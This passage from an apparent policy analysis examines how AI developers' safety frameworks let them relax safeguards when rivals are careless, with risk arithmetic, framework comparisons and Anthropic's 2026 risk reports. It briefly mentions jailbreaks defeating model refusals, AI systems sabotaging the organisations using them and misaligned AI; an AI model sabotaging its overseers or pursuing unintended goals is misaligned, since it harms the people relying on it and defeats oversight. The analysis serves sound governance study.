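Once a rival's model is on sale, a developer can buy access, run the tests it uses on its own models and try to get past the safeguards. Testing is easiest with an open-weight model, because the developer can remove the safeguards and see what the model can do. With a closed model, the developer may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or has one that its safeguards block.

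These tests still leave a lot of doubt. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections before it knew for certain whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company that can be unsure about its own model will usually know less about someone else's. Rivals may keep some safeguards secret, and their public claims may exaggerate what their models can do. Companies can reduce these problems by testing together, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

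Mistakes about rivals can lead a developer to underestimate the risk its new model adds. Suppose the developer believes the rival's model gives the misuser a 6 percent chance, but it missed one of the rival's safeguards and the true figure is 4.5 percent. The misuser's best alternative to the new model is then the developer's own previous model, at 5 percent. The new model therefore adds 1.5 percentage points, three times what the developer calculated.

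A developer can't test its rivals' future models, but it still has to account for them, because its new model may be on sale for a year and rivals will change theirs in that time. Suppose misusers make their attempts evenly through the year. If the rival releases a model after three months that gives them the same 6.5 percent chance of success as the developer's, the new model adds 0.5 percentage points for three months and nothing afterwards, which averages 0.125 points over the year. If the rival instead repairs its safeguards after three months, so that the developer's previous model again becomes the best alternative, the new model adds 0.5 points for three months and 1.5 points for nine. That averages 1.25 points, ten times as much. Today's tests of the rival's model would give the same result in both cases.

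The policies in force in 2025 treated such forecasts differently. Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards based on a prediction that a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a capability threshold. OpenAI first had to "rigorously confirm" that a rival had developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders can check OpenAI's condition more easily, at least for released models, but it may lead to a late response. Anthropic's allows an earlier response but relies on the company's own judgment about its competitors.

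A developer could make its forecasts easier to check by writing down in advance which models it expects each rival to release, by when and with which safeguards. Outsiders could then compare the forecast with what happened. The comparison would be harder to interpret if the developer had acted on its forecast, because a rival that released its model on the expected date might have hurried in response.

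A wrong forecast also does more damage when the decision based on it cannot be reversed. A developer that relaxed its filters because it expected a dangerous rival model can tighten them again if the model never appears, but it cannot take back weights it published for the same reason.

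## Clauses that tie a developer's safeguards to its rivals'

Some developers' safety frameworks contain competitor clauses, which make a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six of them referred to marginal risk relative to competitors: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The other seven were xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver, G42 and Shanghai AI Lab.

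The count of six includes implicit references, so a stricter count would be smaller. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that they might lower their protections because of other companies' conduct. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made the comparison with other companies at an earlier step, when deciding whether a model was dangerous enough to need special protection.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, and Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework had no clause tying safeguards to those of rivals. Anthropic introduced a broad one in October 2024, and by the end of April 2025 all six companies had some form of one.

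| Policy | What triggers the comparison | What it can change | Conditions and duties in the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | Anthropic's restrictions on itself | Consult governmental authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 and May 2025 | A rival has passed a capability threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk to the world | Required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
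| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has developed or released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Required safeguards against the same danger | Confirm the facts; no meaningful rise in overall risk; tell the public; stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Whether Google DeepMind adopts its own | None |
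| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models of similar ability have weaker security | Security levels | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | The catastrophe would happen without Meta's model | Whether the model counts as critical | None |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | How dangerous Microsoft judges the model to be | None |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | Whether the model crosses a threshold | None |

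### Anthropic, from emergency to competition

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor building ever more powerful AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped the actor. AI also had to be useful in stopping the actor, and Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governmental authorities.

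A careless competitor would hardly have met that description. A company that sells a model that can help with biological weapons, and filters it poorly because good filters annoy customers, is negligent rather than malicious. Weakening Anthropic's own filters would do nothing to stop that company.

Under the clause of October 2024, which Anthropic kept in its revision of May 2025, it could loosen its safeguards because of a single rival. The rival only had to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent protections, and pose "a serious risk for the world" as a result. Anthropic's reason for loosening had also changed, from the 2023 reason that its own AI might help prevent a catastrophe to the safeguard argument, that its safeguards would no longer prevent much.

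Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards "because" the extra risk attributable to it would be small. Under this wording, the small increase follows from the rival's carelessness, and Anthropic doesn't have to check it in each case. If many misusers knew of Anthropic's model but not the rival's, the increase might not be small.

Anthropic attached a demanding political duty to the clause. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. A company would be reluctant to announce that its whole industry had become dangerous, so the duty may have discouraged Anthropic from using the clause casually. But Anthropic could have met this duty without persuading anyone, and its safeguards would still have been lower. The company rewrote the whole policy in February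 2026.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the second version of its policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The clause covers rival systems at either of the framework's two danger levels. "High" means that a system significantly increases existing dangers, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. "Critical" means that it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by helping an expert design a new pathogen. If a rival develops or releases such a system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own on four conditions:

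- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The adjustment may apply only to the capability area where the rival has been careless. For example, a rival with weak protection against biological misuse would give OpenAI no reason to relax its protection against cyberattack.

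Unlike Anthropic in 2024, OpenAI must assess the effect on overall risk before it acts. But the framework counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI could still meet the condition if weaker filters led to more attacks, as long as they all stayed below that scale. OpenAI notes that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

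OpenAI's post announcing the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a system that a rival has developed and not released. Criminals can't use an unreleased model unless someone steals it or its developer loses control of it, so it does little to make OpenAI's filters redundant. The trigger alone would not stop OpenAI from relaxing its filters in such a case, but the condition about overall risk normally should.

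The promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's sets a floor. Suppose a careless company's filters stop 40 of every 100 dangerous requests, and OpenAI's stop 95. If the other conditions held, OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 41. If every developer adopted the same clause, a third company that stops 60 could also go down to 41, but the careless company could not use the clause because no company has weaker filters. The clause would not allow any company to fall below 40, but all of them might end up close to it.

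Anthropic's 2024 clause had no such floor. Two companies with that wording could each cite the other to justify lowering their safeguards step by step.

OpenAI's floor moves with its rival's safeguards. If the careless company improved its filters to stop 70 requests, OpenAI would have to stop more than 70, but the clause doesn't require it to return to 95. Applying the floor also requires ranking two sets of safeguards, which is hard if one company has good filters but sells to anyone, while the other checks its customers carefully but has bad filters.

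### Rivals in OpenAI's ordinary reviews

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the safeguards for a dangerous model and advises the company's leadership on whether to release it. Under the framework, the group bases its judgment partly on the risk already present from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. It assesses that risk using public evidence about their safeguards, a lower standard than rigorous confirmation.

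If the group is undecided about whether a model's filters are good enough, a competitor's weak safeguards could tip the decision towards release without OpenAI formally adjusting its requirements. The rules for these reviews don't require OpenAI to announce that a rival's weakness affected the outcome. OpenAI does promise elsewhere in the framework to publish context that was decisive in a release decision, but it may redact or summarise what it publishes.

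The clause may also let OpenAI shorten a halt in development. The framework's guideline for a Critical model is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Because OpenAI lists this halt among its safeguard guidelines, and the competitor clause applies to Critical systems as well as High ones, the company could argue that a rival's poorly protected Critical system lets it resume development sooner. A stricter reading is that a halt is not a "level of safeguards", so the clause doesn't apply to it.

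### Google DeepMind's narrower version

In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its framework might depend on whether similar organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind could therefore cite the failure of enough competitors to adopt comparable rules as a reason not to follow its own, even if no competitor had released a dangerous model.

Google DeepMind removed the sentence in September 2025. The new version lets the company adjust its recommended security levels, which protect a model's weights from theft, if the model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The company says higher security brings limited benefit in that case.

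That reason is strongest when the other model is open-weight, because a criminal who can download equivalent weights has little need to steal Google DeepMind's. If the other model is closed, a thief must still break into a company to get it, and a second poorly guarded set of weights gives him another chance. Google DeepMind's wording covers both cases and has none of OpenAI's conditions, so it does not require Google DeepMind to announce the change or stay above the other company's level. Google DeepMind still has a commercial reason to protect its weights, because it would lose a valuable product if thieves copied them.

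The September version keeps a more general statement that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This statement could be an argument for an industry-wide agreement or an excuse for a company to wait until there is one.

### Meta's test and OpenAI's

Meta's February 2025 framework includes the comparison with rivals in its definition of a dangerous model. It sets thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model meets the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The framework has no clause allowing Meta to lower its safeguards in response to a rival.

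Suppose a terrorist group can't make a certain weapon with ordinary tools but could with the help of either of two models, X and Y, which different companies have released without safeguards.

| What the group can use | Can it make the weapon? |
|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | No |
| X | Yes |
| Y | Yes |
| X and Y | Yes |

Under Meta's test, Y is critical only if the group could not make the weapon without it. The group could use X instead, so Y is not critical, and the same reasoning applies to X. Neither model meets the threshold, even though the group needs one of them to make the weapon.

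OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons gives a different result. A model reaches it if it would give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. X and Y both would, so both are High, and Y would be High even if X didn't exist. OpenAI would have to protect Y and could cite X only as a reason to protect it less strictly, whereas Meta could cite X to argue that Y never reached Meta's threshold.

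Under a literal reading of Meta's test, a danger that another available model would create on its own never counts, however grave. The order of release also matters. If Meta released Y before X existed, Y would be critical until X came out. This would give a developer a reason to hope that a rival caught up.

The test is also hard to apply when a model changes only the probability that an attack succeeds. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts by misusers, 65 succeeded with the newest model available and 60 would have succeeded without it. So the model was essential to five of the successes but not to the other 60. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta puts its definition into practice, so the company may not apply it literally.

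OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for which dangers to track, one of which is that a harm must be "net new". But OpenAI defined this as a harm that people could not bring about with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. Meta's comparison includes other frontier models, so a harm can cease to be net new for Meta once a competitor's model has made it possible.

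Microsoft gives less weight than Meta does to comparing a new model with existing tools. It considers available tools and open-weight models alongside factors such as possible safeguards and ways society might limit the harm. Amazon compares its models with existing tools when assessing risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from cyberattacks. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon compares against the tools available on a fixed date, so as those tools improve, a new model has to be more dangerous than its predecessors to stand out.

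One company's decision can therefore alter another's assessment. When Meta decides how to release a model that falls below its critical threshold, it also weighs the model's benefits, and Williams and colleagues suggest that this could lead it to accept weaker protections. Other companies that include Meta's models in their comparisons might then weaken their own protections.

### Reasons and reactions in April 2025

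OpenAI presented its clause as a response to shifts at the frontier, where a careless rival could undercut its safeguards. It wrote that it included the requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

Williams and colleagues found that no company's framework gave the cost of safeguards as a reason, but cost may still influence a company that never mentions it. They also point out that stricter protection can bring commercial advantages, such as customers' trust and a head start on future regulation, so a rival's weak safeguards don't always make it a stronger competitor.

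Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework had drawn criticism, partly over the clause. The Decoder covered the framework alongside reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and summarised the clause as allowing adjustments as long as overall risk did not increase. OpenAI had promised slightly less, because it ruled out only a meaningful increase and would itself judge what counted as meaningful.

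In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentator called the framework's standard for High safeguards "super vague" and found it unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Such vagueness would also weaken the clause, because outsiders who can't tell how strong OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to be will struggle to tell whether it has lowered them or kept them above a rival's.

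The clause also applies only to the dangers that OpenAI tracks. The same revision dropped persuasion from that list, so OpenAI can relax its safeguards against AI-driven persuasion without meeting any of the four conditions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's argument for dropping it entirely unconvincing.

### OpenAI's framework after the summer of 2026

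In August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that Astra might have Critical cyber ability, it also promised to change the Preparedness Framework. The new version would bring together safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect what future models could do. OpenAI did not mention the competitor clause. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching dangers it had only imagined before.

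The clause was still part of the policy two weeks later. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model under the existing framework and referred readers to the April 2025 announcement. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further changes, including stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It is still unclear whether the rewritten framework will keep the competitor clause. As its safeguards become stricter, the company could gain more by using the clause.

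OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California's law and the European Union's code of practice. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The document's rules for accepting risk contain no exception for a careless competitor. California holds developers to what they publish, so OpenAI probably could not use the Preparedness Framework's clause to excuse a breach of this document. But OpenAI decides what counts as acceptable, and could take rivals into account in doing so.

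OpenAI's best-known safety decisions of 2026 went the opposite way from what the clause permits. It required its strictest security for work on Astra and kept many projects paused until they met the new standard. It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was necessary to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", so the company evidently expected others to reach similar abilities.

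Those decisions reveal little about how OpenAI weighs rivals in its ordinary release reviews, and the other companies' comparisons are even harder to observe. OpenAI must announce any adjustment it makes under its clause, so outsiders can look for one. When a Meta model stays below the critical threshold because a rival's model is just as dangerous, Meta has no exception to announce. Microsoft and Amazon could likewise judge a model less dangerous because of what is already available, without lowering a safeguard.

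OpenAI's leaders have since proposed another way to deal with careless rivals. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards that would require every developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that one aim was to keep developers that put safety first from suffering a competitive disadvantage. The competitor clause addresses that disadvantage by letting the careful company relax its safeguards, but a common standard would require careless companies to strengthen theirs. A company bound by such a standard could not cite a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to fall below it.

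## Anthropic's 2026 policy and its risk reports

Anthropic dropped its competitor clause in February 2026, along with the promise that the clause qualified. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which implied a promise to pause whenever its safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains no such promise. Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on several parties and none of them can keep it low alone. Four revisions followed between April and July, and the latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the same reason.

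The competitor clause had included an exception for cases where rivals were careless since October 2024, so Anthropic isn't quite right to describe its old promise as taking no account of what rivals did. The larger change in 2026 was to the default. Anthropic previously had to wait for its safeguards unless it invoked the exception, but now it may go ahead if it publicly explains why it thinks the risk is justified.

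### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of measures it expects to take whatever its rivals do, and one of measures it thinks every frontier developer should take to keep catastrophic risk low. It says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers | Does it expect to meet the recommendation? |
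|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep its present filters, access controls and security, or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, without a guarantee |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on specific threats | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with much tighter security | Not stated |
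| AI systems that sabotage the organisations using them | Report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that such sabotage will not make a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, without a guarantee |
| AI that automates research, above all AI research | Ambitious security projects; logs of all critical development work; tests of its models' goals; outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the AI systems themselves | It expects to lead the industry, but guarantees no level of safety |

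The lists differ most in the last row, where Anthropic thinks all the other dangers could start to develop very quickly. Its recommendation there would probably require security good enough to stop state-backed thieves. Karnofsky sees no way to reach that level soon without nearly pausing, so promising to follow the recommendation would have been close to promising to pause.

Anthropic publishes its plans as dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them "ambitious, yet achievable" and grades itself on them, but they are not hard commitments. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that matched the combined results of the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence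 that Anthropic acts on its goals. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and a goal chosen because it is achievable will rarely force a company to stop.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in the policy's version log in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification created no duty. Anthropic also writes in version 3.4 that it "would strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even where the policy doesn't require it.

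### What Anthropic must do when it cites its rivals

Special rules apply if Anthropic determines that the industry-wide absolute risk from systems like its own is high, and if it justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis, its name for a comparison with the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Its risk report must then cover four matters:

- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
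- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy;
- what it has done to make the public aware of the risk and to encourage regulation.

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a risk report. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies.

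In the earlier table, a misuser's chance of making a biological weapon rises from 6 to 6.5 percent with a new model. If Anthropic were the developer and wanted to rely on the half-point difference, it would have to admit that 6.5 percent is high, explain how it knows what the rival's model can do, and describe its lobbying. If the difference played a major role, Anthropic would also need approval from both bodies. It could then release the model. The rules set no level of risk above which Anthropic can't rely on the comparison, and unlike OpenAI's clause, they don't require the developer to stay safer than the rival.

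The rules also depend on Anthropic's own judgment that the risk is high, so the rewrite doesn't remove the incentive to understate risk that Williams and Freund described. Under version 3, Anthropic has a reason to call its absolute risk low, because it then avoids the four disclosures and the extra approval. It also has a reason to describe the comparison as a minor factor, because it then has to make the disclosures but doesn't need the approval. The promise of candour works against this incentive, as does outside review, which the trust has been able to request since April. But the trust can't veto changes to the policy, because the board approves them and only has to consult the trust.

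### When rivals' conduct binds Anthropic

An appendix lists three situations in which competitors' actions increase Anthropic's duties. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and release as needed until it does. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

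In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make that argument about its own model. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay if necessary.

In the third situation, a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

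| Competitors close to building a highly capable model | Anthropic's duty to delay |
|---|---|
| None, on clear evidence | Until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| All of them careful, on strong evidence | Until it matches their protection |
| At least one careless | None |
| Anthropic can't tell | Depends on its best judgment |

One careless competitor near the frontier is therefore enough to remove any duty to delay, and the pace argument assumes that there is one. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it may relax its safeguards, whereas Anthropic has to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. Because a company usually knows little about its competitors' security, OpenAI's rule tends to keep its safeguards in place, while Anthropic's tends to free it from having to match its rivals. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the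 information to tell which situation it is in.

### The February risk report

Anthropic published its first report under the new policy, the *Risk Report* (2026), in February 2026. In it, the company rated four risks, with most of the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It rated the risk of sabotage by AI and the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research very low, and the risk from new weapons low but with substantial uncertainty.

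Anthropic said its assessments would address both marginal and absolute risk. It defined absolute risk as the risk across the industry if all developers had models and practices similar to its own. In both weapons sections, it gave marginal and absolute risk the same rating.

This is an unusual meaning of "absolute". The earlier example shows how it differs from the other meanings. In that example, two rivals each have a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer has a 1 percent chance. The risks are independent and the rivals don't react.

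| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| The careful developer's own risk | 1% |
| What it adds to its rivals' risk | 0.92 points |
| Total if all three companies were like it (Anthropic's "absolute" risk) | 2.97% |
| Actual total | 8.76% |

Anthropic's measure is a demanding test of a company's own conduct, because having worse rivals doesn't lower the figure. If one of the careless companies applied it, that company would get 11.53 percent and could not use the other's conduct as an excuse. But the measure leaves out the danger that actual rivals pose, so a careful company could truthfully report a low "absolute" risk while total risk was very high. Confusingly, the policy's instructions for assessing each danger also use "absolute" for the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards.

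No decision in February depended on marginal risk, because Anthropic considered the risk low in both absolute and marginal terms. Its argument about known weapons relied on its filters. Anthropic knew of no publicly available jailbreak that worked across the whole range of dangerous questions, although fixing the ones it found privately had taken longer than it hoped. In the same passage, it wrote that well-known jailbreaks defeat the refusals of most current models unless filters like its own protect them. This implies that a misuser could easily turn to many rival models, and a developer could base an argument about safeguards on that, but Anthropic used the claim to explain why its filters mattered.

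The section on new weapons gives a different reason for accepting risk, one that would apply even to a company with no competitors. Stronger filters could hold back useful research in the life sciences, and Anthropic wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test for society.

### Acceleration and benefits

Near the end of the February report, Anthropic acknowledged that it may speed up other developers, who could build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. Those developers could train on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which its terms forbid. They could also learn from leaks or work out how Anthropic had improved its models. Its commercial success could attract investment to the whole industry and increase the supply of computing power.

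Anthropic didn't know whether this acceleration raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation. But it could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring very advanced AI before hardware becomes plentiful enough to speed up progress even more. Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings but did not estimate them. Without an estimate, it can't show that its marginal risk is low in the fuller sense of the earlier formula, which accounts for how the developer's conduct changes its rivals' conduct.

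The company then listed the benefits of staying at the frontier. It said it could direct extra effort to especially useful applications, make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to adopt, and inform governments and the public about AI with more credibility than an outsider would have. Its examples included widely used methods for making models behave as intended and discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofits. The second benefit is the participation argument's claim that a careful developer makes others safer. That claim depends on rivals adopting the practices, so the nonprofit discounts don't support it.

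Anthropic concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but it did not quantify the costs or the benefits. That matters little while the risks really are low. The company wrote that if risks rose, its argument might have to rely more on the benefits. An unquantified list of benefits would then be a weak basis for accepting a serious chance of catastrophe.

### The August report and METR's reviews

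According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from very low to low. It also disclosed an unreleased internal model, "Model 2", that it had no plans to sell.

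Anthropic's decision on misalignment doesn't appear to have depended on comparison with rivals. The August *Risk Report* (2026) based its case on eight claims about Anthropic's own models, safeguards and analysis, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. None of the claims compares the company with another. On automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, so that decision didn't need the comparison either.

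The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were not running on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap was therefore still open in February 2026, when the company rated the risk from known weapons very low and described regular tests to check that its filters worked the same way on different platforms. Any rival that compared its safeguards with Anthropic's at the time would have credited Anthropic with filters that were not running everywhere.

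The February report's section on automated research took up about five pages, compared with 45 for sabotage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had shared non-public material with METR. METR (2026) published the review in May, in an original and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. The finding doesn't show that the risk was high, but it does show the value of outside review, because the low rating also kept the rules on marginal risk from applying.

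The August report led to a narrower disagreement. Under the policy, the threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic observes AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they otherwise would, or expects them to, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

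Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

Anthropic has also changed the definition several times. In February it was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Since 8 July, a week before the August report's cutoff date, steady or slowing progress no longer meets the threshold, even if AI tools make it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, which is a reasonable aim. But Anthropic still writes the definition that determines when its own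 duties in the appendix begin.

On November 5, METR published a broader assessment. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but was uncertain. Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the basis for the decision.

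The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027, may be the first in which Anthropic has to decide whether it can still call the risk low without comparing itself with other developers.

### The dispute over the broken promise

Karnofsky defends the rewrite partly by predicting that rivals would exploit a lone pause. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also considers the old strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. By the company's own account, which thezvi summarises, the old policy did some good. It led to stronger safeguards at Anthropic, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind then wrote frameworks of their own. But it didn't produce agreement about how dangerous models were, and governments acted slowly.

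thezvi accepts that a promise can be a mistake but argues that breaking it still has a price. People relied on this one, and he thinks withdrawing it made future trust and coordination harder, both among the companies and with governments. He gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change in advance. A defender could reply that Anthropic always called the policy a living document and that its 2024 clause had warned readers about competitors. That weakens the charge of bad faith but doesn't answer the point about coordination. The best solution to the problem Anthropic describes is an agreement among developers, and developers are less likely to agree to a joint pause if they have seen one of them drop a promise when competition made it costly.

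In a follow-up post, thezvi separately objected to the new policy's content, calling it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time and readers have to trust the company. He also pointed out that if the industry-wide recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is unsafe by its own standard. Anthropic would answer that one company's compliance can't make the industry safe. That is true, but Anthropic could still reduce its own share of the risk.

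Williams and Freund's verdict was more mixed. Their point about incentives favours the rewrite, because a company that has not promised to pause has less reason to distort its findings to avoid pausing. The risk reports give that view some support. After the August edition, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the reports, since Anthropic had disclosed a lot of information it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

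The criticism continued into the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitments in a long list of complaints about the company. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including strict biological filters and a delay to the Mythos model. thezvi agreed that these had cost Anthropic a lot, though he thought other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. The decisions are evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety, but they provide less assurance than a rule specifying when it will.

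On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's stock market launch, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the company's risk-taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported it in the center's own newsletter, *AISN #86*, and noted that the launch raised more than $81 billion. Having public shareholders may make it harder for Anthropic to pause voluntarily.

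Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next main training run. The policy probably didn't require it. Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, because OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher. It could hardly have had strong evidence that every competitor was careful either, after a year of hacking incidents involving AI agents. The delay supports Karnofsky's view that a company can stop without having promised to. Anthropic's rivals couldn't have predicted the delay from the policy, and they can't predict from it when Anthropic will start again.

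## Whether one more weakly guarded model leaves total risk unchanged

The safeguard argument depends on the claim that people stopped by one developer's safeguards will turn to a rival's weakly guarded model. The criminal group in the earlier example tried every model on sale, but real misusers may be less thorough, and AI can cause some harm without anyone misusing it.

Williams and colleagues examined the claim separately for misuse, accidents and loss of control. It is most plausible for misuse, because someone who wants harmful help has a reason to look for a model that gives it.

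### Misusers and their alternatives

Suppose a developer lowers its safeguards to match those of an equally capable rival. Williams and colleagues write that misuse risk would stay the same only if misusers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, and they don't claim that these are the only conditions.

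Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may not know which model would help him most. Companies don't advertise poor filters, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities may be secret. He might ask the assistant already on his phone and give up if it refuses. If that assistant's developer has relaxed its filters, he gets help he would not have found elsewhere.

Switching can also be hard, particularly from a closed model to an open-weight one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so it can't run on an ordinary laptop. An organised hacking group can rent computers powerful enough to run it, but a lone novice would have to find a company that hosts the model and perhaps learn to use unfamiliar software.

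A small calculation shows how much this matters. The criminal group had a 4 percent chance of getting past weak safeguards and a 1 percent chance of getting past strong ones. Let *s* be the chance that the group knows of the rival's weakly guarded model and can use it. While the careful developer keeps its strong safeguards, the group's chance of getting help is

4*s* + 1(1 − *s*) = 1 + 3*s* percent.

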